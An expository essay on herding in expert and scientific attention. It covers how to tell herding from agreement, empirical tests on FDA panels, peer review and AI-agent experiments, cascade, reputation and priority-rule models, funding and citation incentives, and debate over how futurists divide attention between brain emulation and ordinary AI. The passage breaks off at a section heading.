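# Herding in Expert Attention: Why Thinkers Cluster on a Few Future Scenarios and Issues

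## What herding is and how to tell it from agreement

Herding in expert attention is the tendency of researchers, forecasters and commentators to gather on a few topics or views because other people have already gathered there. Economists developed the idea mainly to explain why investors in financial markets buy and sell together, and built the basic models in the early 1990s. Others have since applied it to science. In *Herding, social influences and behavioural bias in scientific research*, the economist Michelle Baddeley (2015) argues that scientists feel the same pressures and follow fashions much as other people do, and that this can distort research or stop it altogether. Baddeley hopes that reviewers and editors who know about the danger will judge new work more fairly.

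Herding is hard to check for because people who simply agree also form crowds. In an invented example, a hundred analysts study how a country might get its electricity in 2060. Between them they have written ten scenarios, the planners' term for descriptions of how events might unfold, which need not be forecasts. Eighty of the analysts work on the scenario in which solar panels and batteries supply nearly all the electricity. The other twenty are spread across the remaining nine, and only one person studies the scenario in which a huge volcanic eruption dims the sun for three years.

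Eighty out of a hundred is clustering, which means that attention is concentrated, whatever the cause. Attention herding is one possible cause, in which people choose what to study because others study it, beyond what the topic's own merits would justify. In opinion herding, people move their beliefs, or at least their stated forecasts and judgements, towards those of others, beyond what their evidence would justify. What people study can differ from what they believe. One analyst may spend ten years on the solar future while privately giving it a one-in-five chance, and another may be certain of it but find it too dull to study.

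Both kinds of herding involve a comparison with what someone would have done without knowing others' choices. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) defines an investor as herding if she would have bought without knowing what others had decided, but doesn't buy after learning that they stayed out, or the other way round. For the solar analysts, the comparison is with what each would have studied without knowing what the others were doing, which nobody can observe.

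The definition includes the words "beyond what would justify" because following a crowd is often sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar city who picks the busy restaurant, relying on what the other diners know. Sensible copying can still lead a whole group to the wrong conclusion through what economists call an information cascade, in which each person reasonably ignores their own evidence and copies those who chose earlier.

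### Innocent explanations

The eighty may have good reasons for choosing solar. It may be the most likely future, or the one where bad planning would do the most harm. Suppose each of the hundred analysts, without communicating with the others, gives the solar future a 30 per cent chance and every other future a lower one, then works on the most likely. All hundred would choose solar, which is more clustering than in the original example, even though nobody copied anyone.

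Experts may also agree because they have seen the same evidence. If a laboratory reports a steep fall in battery prices, analysts who have never met will revise their views in the same direction in the same week. Bikhchandani and Sharma call the market version "spurious herding". When interest rates jump, for example, shares become less attractive, and investors sell at the same time because they all read the same news. In a second case, which is easier to overlook, domestic investors can hold only domestic assets, while foreign investors can choose between markets. When prospects abroad worsen, the foreign investors buy into the domestic market and the domestic investors sell to them. This looks like one herd buying and another selling, though each investor may have decided alone.

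Researchers also have limited options. Perhaps nobody can say much about a future built on fusion power until someone builds a working plant, and perhaps nobody has usable data on three years of dim sunlight. If solar is the only topic that yields results within a year, people who want results will work on solar.

A common topic also makes results comparable. When eighty analysts run eighty models on the same assumptions, any difference in the answers comes from the models, which nobody could tell if each analyst modeled a different future. This explanation is the hardest to separate from herding, because an analyst who joins for the sake of comparison does choose solar because others study it. But the others' work also makes solar a more useful topic to study. The choice counts as attention herding only to the extent that it goes beyond what the value of comparison justifies, and in practice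 people will disagree about where that point is.

Each of these explanations predicts about eighty analysts on solar, and so does herding, so a headcount does little to tell them apart. In *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2013) studied papers in the American Physical Society's Physical Review journals and found that new papers were more likely to be in fields that already had many. They concluded that scientists generally follow hot topics. They may be right, but a fruitful field would attract many papers year after year even if every physicist judged independently.

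The economist Charles Manski called the general difficulty the reflection problem. Manski (2006) gave two possible reasons why members of a group act alike: each person responds to how common the behaviour is in the group, or they all face similar surroundings. Manski (1993) argued in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* that an observer who sees only how people behave cannot tell whether the group influences its members without already knowing who belongs to which group. Even then, whether the observer can tell depends on how group membership relates to whatever else affects the behaviour. Researchers studying financial markets were slow to recognise this problem. Economists writing for the New York Fed complained that earlier researchers had looked for clustered trades and called them herding when they found them.

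Attention can cluster even when nobody copies anyone else. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) measures this with AI agents in place of people. Each agent read the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular articles that the American Economic Review published in 2025 and chose which to read in full. Five hundred of the agents chose with no information about the others, yet about a fifth of the papers received four fifths of their choices. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when every paper gets equal attention and approaches one when a single paper gets it all, averaged 0.753. It rose to 0.844 for another five hundred agents, who saw how many earlier agents in their own community had picked each paper.

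So copying added to the concentration, but most of it existed without copying. The ranking of papers hardly changed between the two conditions, which means the agents who could see the counts mostly concentrated further on papers they would have liked anyway. All the agents were instances of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and share tastes more closely than members of any human profession do, so the level without copying could well be lower for people, though it would not be zero.

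### Four tests

One approach is to compare the attention a topic gets with a benchmark of importance, which is an independent measure of how much attention it deserves. The benchmark might be deaths for a disease, or probability multiplied by damage for a future. If the solar future accounts for 35 per cent of the total on such a measure but has 80 per cent of the analysts, the gap needs an explanation.

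The gap is evidence of a poor division of labour, but only indirect evidence of herding. The analysts in their sealed rooms would produce a larger gap without copying anyone, and a herd might happen to settle on the right topic and produce no gap. A measure of importance also leaves out whether progress is possible. The benchmark itself can easily be skewed by attention or herding. Chupilkin compared the agents' choices with citations and downloads and found a modest match with citations (a rank correlation of 0.288 for the agents choosing alone) and almost none with downloads (0.044). But citations and downloads are themselves records of attention, as Chupilkin notes, and are weak evidence of a paper's quality. The analysts' own probabilities have a similar defect, because opinion herding that inflated the odds of the solar future would also inflate the benchmark.

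Another test compares people whose careers depend on the group's approval with people whose careers do not, such as junior researchers with tenured or retired ones, or named forecasters with anonymous ones. It relies on the idea of reputational herding, which is following others because being wrong alone damages a reputation more than being wrong together. Baddeley (2017), in *Experts in policy land*, argues that reputations survive better inside the group and that contradicting the consensus can seriously harm an expert who is still building a career. If reputational herding keeps the eighty together, clustering should be strongest among people whose careers depend most on the group's approval.

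Finding no difference between the juniors and established experts would not mean much, because the established experts might stay with solar just as stubbornly for a different reason. Baddeley also points out that they have spent years on a method or theory and resist giving it up. If the juniors do cluster more, they may just have trained more recently, or work on whatever their supervisors have money for. Herding also doesn't require a career motive. The abstract of *modelling the effects of subjective and objective decision making*, a study of peer review, reports that scientists who want only to promote the truth can still be influenced so much by their peers' behaviour that the community risks converging on a wrong answer.

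Better evidence comes from an outside event that changes a topic's popularity without changing its merit. Chupilkin created such events in twenty new communities of ten agents each, using twenty papers drawn at random from those that the independent agents had found moderately appealing. In each community, ten of the papers started with five invented selections and the other ten with none, and each paper had this head start in half of the communities. Agents chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had the head start and 14 per cent of the time when it did not. Merit cannot explain the difference, because the papers were the same in both conditions. The effect was no weaker among the last five agents than among the first five, although ten choices is a short history.

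Outside the laboratory, events rarely change a topic's popularity without also changing the evidence or the funding. A film about a volcanic winter might come close. A real eruption would make the topic fashionable but also teach everyone something about the risk, and a new grant programme changes what people can afford to study. Even an event that changed only popularity would not show why people followed the crowd. The agents who followed the invented counts may have treated them as honest evidence of quality, which is reasonable when nobody has said that the numbers are fake.

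The remaining test uses the order in which people state their views. If later speakers copy earlier ones, it should matter who goes first, and agreement should fall when everyone has to answer at once. In 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) switched its advisory committees of outside experts from sequential to simultaneous voting. Unanimous votes fell from around 45 per cent of questions to 26 per cent. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, fitted a model of voting to the change. They estimated that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9 per cent of the sequential votes were herd votes. On a panel of a dozen, that is about one vote per question, which is enough to make a vote with one dissenter unanimous.

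*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, an analysis of 563 of these meetings from 1999 to 2016, complicates this reading. Under the new rule, members could no longer wait to learn from each other's votes, so they had more reason to question each other beforehand, and their discussions were more varied. When the analysis controls for that variety, the direct effect of the voting rule on unanimity shrinks by more than half and becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the discussions were not randomly assigned, how much each cause contributed remains uncertain, but a drop in unanimity after such a reform does not measure vote-copying alone.

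Speaking order is also hard to interpret. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers one FDA panel on heart and circulation devices, in meetings between 1997 and 2005 that had at least one dissenting vote. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when voting was simultaneous. If members simply copied earlier speakers, those who spoke later would be less likely to end up in the minority. One possible explanation is anti-herding, in which people shift their stated views away from others' views to stand out. If some late speakers copy and others anti-herd, the average effect of speaking order can be near zero even though nearly everyone is reacting to earlier speakers.

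The cleanest test so far of whether speaking order causes herding found no such effect. In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) studied 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most critical reviewer to open it for the rest. Reviewers often complied, and the favourable reviewer opened 53 per cent of discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second. If the opening speaker influenced the others, papers in the first group should have done better. The conference accepted 21 per cent of them and 25 per cent of the second group. Chance could easily produce that difference, and it is in the opposite direction from what herding would cause.

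That is good evidence that the first speaker had little extra influence. It is weaker evidence that reviewers judged independently, because their scores converged by about the same amount in both groups. The organisers expected reviewers to read each other's written reviews as part of the discussion, so anyone inclined to move towards the average could roughly estimate it, whoever spoke first. An order test cannot detect this kind of influence. It is also less reliable for whole research fields, because people who choose a topic later also know more about it, and their agreement with the pioneers may be what the evidence supports.

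### What the next researcher adds

Even if the tests all point towards herding on solar, the eighty analysts may still be doing useful work, and solar may still deserve at least as much attention as the eruption. The next analyst needs to consider how much one more person would add to a topic. On most topics that amount falls as more people join, which economists call diminishing returns. The first few solar analysts work out whether the grid could run on panels and batteries at all, and the next dozen find the cheapest mix. The eightieth adjusts a battery price that three colleagues have already adjusted.

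The solar work as a whole may be far more valuable than anything the eruption analyst will ever produce, but the eighty-first solar analyst may still add almost nothing. A second person on the eruption might find out within months which power stations would run short of fuel. A topic is under-studied when the next researcher would contribute more there than on the crowded topic. A small headcount is only weak evidence of this, because there may be nothing useful to learn about the eruption, or the solar problem may be big enough to need more than eighty analysts. How to divide people among topics is partly a mathematical problem, and the answer depends on how quickly the benefit of adding another researcher falls.

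The returns from adding researchers to a topic do not always fall from the start. A topic with one researcher has no shared data and nobody to catch mistakes, so the second and third researchers may each add more than the first did. On the crowded topic, the gain from comparing results also grows for a while as people join. The solar analysts could therefore fairly object to spreading out evenly. If it takes twenty people to build up shared data and catch each other's mistakes, ten futures with ten people each might produce ten thin bodies of work. This argument supports adding a tenth analyst to solar much more strongly than adding an eightieth.

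## Why individual thinkers join a crowd

The eighty-first solar analyst may know all this and still choose solar. Economists and philosophers have several explanations for that choice, and in most of them it is sensible. The explanations differ on what the analyst gains by joining the crowd, and therefore on what would break it up.

### Copying people who may know more

Two papers published independently in 1992 introduced the standard model of information cascades: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In Banerjee's example, a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be better, but ninety-nine people have a private tip favouring B. The one person whose tip favours A happens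 to choose first and goes to A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels their own, and so chooses A for its slight initial advantage. Everyone after that reasons the same way, and B stays empty although nearly all the tips favoured it.

A simpler version shows how often this goes wrong. Suppose solar and wind are equally likely to be the more fruitful topic, and analysts choose between them in turn. Each has run a small private test that points to the right topic two times in three. Each can see what earlier analysts chose, but not their test results. The first analyst follows the test. The second can infer the first analyst's result from that choice, and makes the same choice if the two tests agree. If they disagree, the evidence is evenly balanced and the second analyst tosses a coin.

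Both analysts choose the right topic if both tests were right (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9), or if only the first was right and the coin favoured the first analyst's choice (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/9). The total probability is 5/9. By the same arithmetic, both choose the wrong topic 2/9 of the time, and they choose different topics the remaining 2/9.

Now suppose that both chose solar and a third analyst's test favours wind. The first choice makes solar twice as likely as wind to be right. The second choice counts for less, because it may have come from the coin. Someone who has just seen one solar choice will pick solar 5/6 of the time if solar is right and 2/3 of the time if it is wrong, so the second choice multiplies the odds by only 5/4, to 5 to 2 for solar. The third analyst's own test halves the odds to 5 to 4, which still favours solar. The third analyst therefore picks solar whatever the test showed,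 the fourth learns nothing from that choice and faces the same odds, and the cascade has begun. If the first two split, their tests cancel and the third analyst is in the same position as the first, but the chance that no cascade starts among the first ten people is only about one in 1,800.

The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore 2/9 divided by 7/9, or about 29 per cent, however many people follow. An analyst who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so a crowd of thousands is hardly more reliable than one person. If a hundred analysts pooled their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

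Cascades are fragile because later choices add no evidence. The odds stay at 5 to 2 even after a thousand people have joined. If somebody publishes one more test of the same quality, and it favours wind, the odds fall to 5 to 4. The next analyst whose private test favours wind then has odds of 5 to 8, which favour wind, and switches. The cascade ends because choices depend on private tests again, though another may start. An analyst with unusually good evidence can also break a cascade. In this example, anyone whose own test is right more than five times in seven should trust it over the crowd.

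In the model, people see others' choices but not the reasons behind them. That fits diners better than scientists, who publish their reasons. But scientists often choose a topic before anyone has published much on it, and they rarely publish failed pilot studies or the doubts that put them off a topic. Peer review can also hide evidence. The Conversation's *Scientists falter as much as bankers in pursuit of answers* describes a computer model in which each scientist leans towards one of two hypotheses and submits a paper supporting it. Reviewers decide whether to publish the paper, and then which hypothesis to favour in their own next submission.

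Two other assumptions matter for research. The first is that each analyst must choose a single topic. Analysts who could divide their time according to their confidence would reveal some of their private evidence by doing so. The second is that solar is worth as much to the thousandth analyst as to the first. With diminishing returns, an analyst might believe that solar is the better topic and still prefer the less crowded one, so a cascade of beliefs in favor of solar would not necessarily lead everyone to work on it.

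### Being wrong in company

Copying can also benefit a copier who learns nothing from it. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) shows how, using a model of managers who care about their reputation for ability in the labour market. Reputational herding in the model depends on the assumption that able people tend to make the same mistakes, because they respond to the same real evidence, while the mistakes of less able people are unrelated.

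Suppose half of all forecasters are able, and neither they nor their employers know which half. The able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80 per cent of the time, so they are all right or all wrong together. The others are in effect tossing coins. Two forecasters speak in turn. An employer assumes both forecasts are honest and later compares them with what happened.

If the second forecaster is wrong and the first is right, the employer knows that they cannot both be able, and puts the chance that the second is able at 13 per cent. If both are wrong, the chance is 46 per cent, because the same bad evidence could have misled two able forecasters. Agreement also helps after a success. The chance is 65 per cent if both are right and 53 per cent if only the second is right.

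A second forecaster whose evidence contradicts the first forecaster's has an even chance of being right. If he reports his evidence honestly, he gets an average rating of 33 per cent, and if he copies the first forecaster, he gets 56. Employers will presumably notice the copying and treat a matching forecast as no evidence either way. The copier's rating then stays at the original 50 per cent, which is still well above 33.

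In the Social Science Space podcast *Michelle Baddeley on the Herd* (2017), Baddeley described joining the crowd as often an astute reading of risk, and cited John Maynard Keynes. Keynes famously remarked that failing conventionally is better for a reputation than succeeding unconventionally. In the example, being right alone earns slightly more than being wrong together, 53 per cent against 46. But if even able forecasters are right only 60 per cent of the time, being wrong together earns 57 per cent and being right alone only 40. Keynes's remark therefore applies best to hard questions, which presumably include most questions about the distant future.

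Reputational herding would disappear if able people's mistakes were unrelated. A wrong forecast would then lower the second forecaster's rating to 29 per cent whatever the first had said. Herding also weakens when forecasters know their own ability. In the example, a forecaster who knew they were able would still do better by copying, but by about 5 percentage points instead of 22. Rewarding forecasters for being right, rather than for looking able, would weaken herding further. Economists have mostly tested the theory on stock analysts and economic forecasters, whose records are easy to score.

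A profession can also stay clustered even if nobody changes their view to please others. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017) describes a profession in which people in senior posts decide whom to promote and slightly favour candidates who share their beliefs. The title refers to beetles that are more prone to eat the eggs of other species than their own. With enough favouritism, false beliefs can persist, and a science may never arrive at the true theory. A survey of such a profession would find sincere agreement, and protecting dissenters from embarrassment would do little, since most of them would already have left.

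### Competing for credit

Scientists also want credit for discoveries, which should push them toward different topics. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, so each newcomer to a crowded topic has a smaller chance of getting it. *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), begins with the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory in the 1770s, but chemists had abandoned it by 1804. If they had all worked on whichever theory looked likelier at the time, nobody would have been developing its rival.

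*Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) describes Kitcher's model and a later one by Michael Strevens. In both, a new scientist knows how many people work on each research programme and how each programme's chance of success grows with its numbers, and can therefore calculate how much joining would add. The community usually does better if a few people work on the less promising programme. Scientists who want credit consider not only a programme's chance of success but also their own chance of being the one to succeed, which draws some of them to the less crowded programme out of self-interest. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens argued that this explains why science has a rule so harsh that it gives nothing to people who were about to make the same discovery.

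The pursuit of credit spreads people across research programmes, but not necessarily enough. Suppose ten scientists can choose between two programmes. The stronger programme succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − 0.7ⁿ) if *n* people join it, and the weaker one with probability 0.4(1 − 0.7ᵐ) if *m* people join it. Members of a successful programme share one unit of credit equally, which represents each having an equal chance of being first.

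| On the stronger programme | On the weaker programme | Expected successes | Expected credit each, stronger | Expected credit each, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.087 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.052 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.089 | 0.118 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.098 | 0.132 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.082 | 0.150 | 0.067 |

Self-interest leads eight scientists to the stronger programme and two to the weaker one. Neither group gains by switching, because a move would lower a scientist's expected credit from 0.102 to 0.096 if they left the weaker programme and from 0.106 to 0.088 if they left the stronger one. Six on the stronger programme and four on the weaker would produce the most expected successes, but that division doesn't last, because a scientist who leaves the weaker programme raises their own expected credit from 0.076 to 0.118. The move adds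 only 0.032 to the stronger programme's chance of success and takes 0.041 from the weaker one's. Most of the mover's new credit comes out of the shares of the six people already there.

Self-interest reduces the expected successes by only about 4 per cent here. Ten high-minded scientists who all joined the likelier programme would do much worse, with 0.875 expected successes. Competition for credit recovers about four fifths of the difference between that figure and the result of the best division. This is roughly Kitcher's point that selfish scientists may divide their work better than selfless ones.

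Strevens later looked for ways the priority rule could fail, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). The paper defines herding as an outcome in which one programme has far more researchers than would be best. One cause is a shared bias towards a programme, for example because scientists overvalue its predictions. Crowding limits the effect, since each newcomer expects less credit, but Strevens notes that it cannot fully undo the bias. In the example, if everyone underrates the weaker programme's chances by a quarter, one of its two members leaves, and the split moves from 8 and 2 to 9 and 1 and stays there. If everyone underrates them by half, both members leave.

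Strevens also considers discoveries whose benefits overlap, such as two cures for the same disease. If a second success would be worthless, the best division of the ten scientists becomes 9 and 1, which gives an 88.0 per cent chance of at least one success. Putting all ten on the stronger programme gives 87.5 per cent, so crowding lowers the chance by only half a percentage point. Critics of a crowded field therefore need to show that the neglected programmes would have produced something different, not just the same answer by another route.

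The models assume a lot about what scientists know and can do. Real scientists can only guess how a programme's chances of success change with its size. *Some Remarks on the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015) points out that moving between programmes is also hard, and suggests that institutions inside and outside science may matter as much as any invisible hand. Strevens imagines a Superintendent who assigns every scientist using the best available guesses. Real funding agencies have only a tiny fraction of that power, though they run schemes to draw people into neglected areas, and their grants determine where there are postdoctoral jobs.

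There is some evidence that scientists choose problems they expect to bring them credit. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes data in which protein structures that looked likely to earn many citations appeared more often in a shared database, which suggests that several teams were working on them at once. This pattern fits the credit models, but it would also occur if each team had independently picked the most important protein.

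### Avoiding risky research

Many scientists would give up some expected credit for a safer result, but the credit models assume they care only about the expected amount. The biologist Carl Bergstrom notes that a funding agency can spread its risk over many projects, while a single scientist usually can't. Employers could insure scientists by paying them the same whether or not a project worked, but this would remove a reason to work hard, because nobody can easily tell bad luck from laziness.

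Weisberg models cautious scientists as walkers on a map. Each of the map's roughly 10,000 squares represents a way of approaching a subject, and the height of a square represents the scientific importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the map is flat, with two hills. "Followers" look at neighbouring squares that others have already tried and move to the best one if it is better than their own. "Mavericks" avoid squares that others have visited. Weisberg measures progress by the share of worthwhile squares that anyone has explored.

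Four hundred mavericks explored 90 per cent of the worthwhile squares in 200 rounds, while 400 followers explored only 17 per cent in 1,000 rounds. Most followers bunched together on low ground and stayed there. Giving them more information did not reliably help. When they could see a little further, they did worse at first, because they mostly saw more low ground that others had tried. Even when each could see about 12 per cent of the map, 150 followers explored only about 40 per cent of the worthwhile squares.

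Weisberg then let followers occasionally jump two squares in the direction that looked best. The idea came from a US National Science Foundation programme that set aside $24 million of a $5.5 billion budget for risky proposals that could skip normal review. Among 200 followers, jumping 2 per cent of the time raised exploration from 10 to 20 per cent, and jumping 10 per cent of the time raised it only to 24 per cent. Weisberg calls the effect small but significant. By comparison, 50 mavericks explored more than 40 per cent.

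These numbers depend heavily on the model's rules. Counting explored squares favours people who avoid each other's squares, though the mavericks also all found the peaks. Mavericks in the model face no penalty for starting from scratch, whereas Weisberg notes that real ones would rarely win grants. Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson argued in 2015 that some of the original 2009 model's conclusions resulted from errors, and that seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy. The model is better evidence that caution can trap a community than of how often this happens.

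Evidence from real grants supports this. Azoulay and Graff Zivin compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives researchers great freedom, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which has short review cycles and does not tolerate failure. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved towards novel lines of work. The comparison adjusts for past achievement, but the Hughes institute may have picked people who were about to do something new anyway.

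### Following the money and the citations

Funders can turn a modest preference for a topic into a crowd. The philosophers David Budtz Pedersen and Vincent Hendricks compare this to a financial bubble in their article "Science Bubbles", summarised in a University of Copenhagen release, *Research funding has become prone to bubble formation* (2013). Financial bubbles need speculators and too much money chasing too few assets. In science, they argue, too much funding goes to a few topics, and researchers who want grants present their work in fashionable terms. The value people put on the research can then diverge from the value of its results.

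Their candidate for a bubble was brain science. The United States had just endorsed a billion-dollar project to map brain activity, and the European Commission had committed €500 million to the Human Brain Project. But many neuroscience papers seemed to have samples too small to support their findings, and studies suggested that people found psychological explanations more convincing when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. This shows that the field could attract money for reasons other than results, not that the money was wasted. An observer in 2013 would have had trouble telling whether this was a bubble or the early years of a good investment.

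Budtz Pedersen and Hendricks also describe pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone privately doubts a programme but wrongly believes that everyone else is convinced. An anonymous vote might quickly end the programme's popularity by revealing these doubts. In a cascade, the same vote would reveal broad support, because people have actually changed their minds about the best choice.

A bubble can also be good for society. *Research Bubbles* (Gersbach and Komarov, 2020) models a society in which people who are too optimistic about research become researchers, and the government relies on their assessments when it decides how much to spend. The resulting bubbles tend to improve welfare, and some forms produce the best possible outcome. This is plausible if society would otherwise spend too little on basic research, though a bubble that corrects total spending can still send the money to the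 wrong topics.

Citations may have a similar effect even without a grant programme. Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, argue that over the preceding fifty years universities and funders came to judge scientists mainly by how often others cite them. Far more people might cite a new paper in a crowded field than in an empty one, so someone who wants citations has a reason to join a crowd even if they think its topic is overrated.

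In their model, an idea goes through exploration, breakthrough and incremental advance. Work in the exploration phase earns few citations, but no breakthrough can happen without it. Their leading example is PCR, the method of copying DNA that now underlies much of biology. In 1967 biologists isolated a heat-loving bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone, and in 1976 others isolated the enzyme that copies its DNA. The papers reporting these discoveries drew little attention. In the 1980s Kary Mullis thought of copying a piece of DNA many times by repeatedly heating and cooling it, but the heat destroyed the enzymes then in use. The Yellowstone bacterium's enzyme survived the heat, which made the method practical to automate, and Mullis won a Nobel Prize for inventing it.

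Bhattacharya and Packalen blame the shift to citations for a general slowdown in scientific progress. The usual rival explanation is that the easy discoveries are gone. They reply that people have often thought so just before great discoveries, as the physicist Albert Michelson did in 1894, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. That is a reason to distrust the rival explanation, but it doesn't establish theirs, which also fits poorly with one of their own examples. Dozens of scientists explored the odd DNA repeats called CRISPR for twenty years after 1987, well into the age of citation counts, with little recognition. Citations evidently didn't stop such work, though there might have been more of it without them. Bhattacharya and Packalen propose measuring novelty as well as citations and rewarding both, which seems practical, since they find that the two are correlated but distinct.

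### Using the same tools and data

People can also converge because they share a tool that works better on some topics than on others. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). A language model used titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 papers (0.75 per cent) that used AI methods, and its choices agreed well with those of human experts.

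To measure breadth, the researchers used another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each field and measured the distance from each batch's average position to its farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

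Individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations each year as those who didn't, and junior ones came to lead projects 1.37 years sooner. But papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work near the same popular topic without building on each other's work.

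The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers in batches of equal size, and does not measure whether science as a whole has narrowed. It also depends on the single most distant paper in each batch. AI papers may lie closer together partly because their abstracts share words such as "neural network", even when their subjects differ. The career advantages are not all due to AI. Hao and colleagues still found them when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

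They found that AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's existing popularity, its impact or its priority among funders, and depended much more on how much data was available. So much of the clustering among AI papers may come from the data rather than from attention herding, though imitation could still add to it. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, studied 227 million works and also found that AI-based research was concentrated in fewer topics. It earned more citations than they thought it deserved, and they warn that scholars may start choosing topics because those topics suit AI and AI brings visibility.

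It is also unclear whether the narrowing is harmful. *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, remarks that it need not be a bad thing. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help with replication and practical solutions, but they worry more about questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

Studies of science as a whole have not found a general narrowing since large language models became popular. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost steadily, but the fall began long before 2022, as the field gathered around deep learning. Health and life sciences appeared to narrow sharply after 2022,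 mostly because papers had adopted a more similar format. Most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, authors' roles and similar matters.

In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. Among 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, the share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4 per cent in 2022 to 35.5 per cent in 2025, and papers in the major fields became more evenly spread across topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI explored more, but they had already done so before 2022. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because a chatbot that helps a biologist read engineering papers may broaden that biologist's work, while a method that needs a million labelled images still draws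 its users to subjects where those images exist.

More capable AI might instead lead scientists toward novel research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things that scientists already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel research only when AI passes some threshold of capability. Hao and colleagues' data cannot show whether AI has crossed such a threshold, because most of the data come from the decades of older machine-learning methods and the results for the years since ChatGPT are preliminary.

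## Brain emulation or ordinary AI: how widely attention should be spread

In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a detailed study of a future in which brain emulations are the first machines to match the full range of human abilities. A brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces how the cells of a scanned brain connect and signal to each other. A good enough copy would think and act much as the original person did, and for the same reasons.

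Hanson kept meeting people who were angry that he had studied brain emulation, because they expected ordinary AI, which programmers write or train without copying a brain, to come first. He replied in a blog post, "Idea Talkers Clump", which Sean Manning, a historian of the ancient world, quotes at length in *Why Does Research Clump?* (2016). Hanson estimated that ordinary AI received at least a hundred times as much attention as emulation, and very much doubted that it was a hundred times as likely. He also argued that attention should be spread more evenly than probability because of diminishing returns, so even if emulation were only a hundredth as likely as ordinary AI, far more than 1 per cent of thinkers should study it.

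Hanson blamed the imbalance on the wish for allies. He wrote that people would rather join others on a popular topic than work on a neglected one, because the company confirms their judgement and they enjoy defending a large group against a small one.

The figure of a hundred was a rough personal estimate, and Hanson offered little evidence about people's motives. The anger is some evidence, since someone who merely thought emulation unlikely would have no obvious reason to mind one economist studying it. But many people probably chose ordinary AI because they thought it far more likely, or because they already knew how to program. The complaint about how attention was divided doesn't depend on their motives.

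By 2019 Hanson had a broader complaint. He told AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, that the risks of AI took up far too large a share of serious thought about the future (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He was worried less about the number of academics than about the tens or hundreds of thousands of people who think about the future on the side, so many of whom had settled on AI risk. He thought a dozen academics could keep asking whether it was time to start work, and a hundred might be justified if the topic also led to advances in areas such as decision theory.

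Hanson wanted futurists to divide their effort roughly in proportion to each scenario's probability, with some extra for scenarios with extreme consequences. He would keep the extra small at first, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until someone has explored it. This is milder than the 2016 rule, under which attention would be spread more evenly than probability.

Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, traced much of Hanson's disagreement with people worried about AI risk to timing. Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, while AI researchers tended to say about fifty years. Forecasts that far apart would lead people to divide their attention differently even if they agreed on the principles for dividing it. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) remarked that the conversation had grown much larger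 and that the people in it no longer seemed to engage with him.

### Sandberg's model

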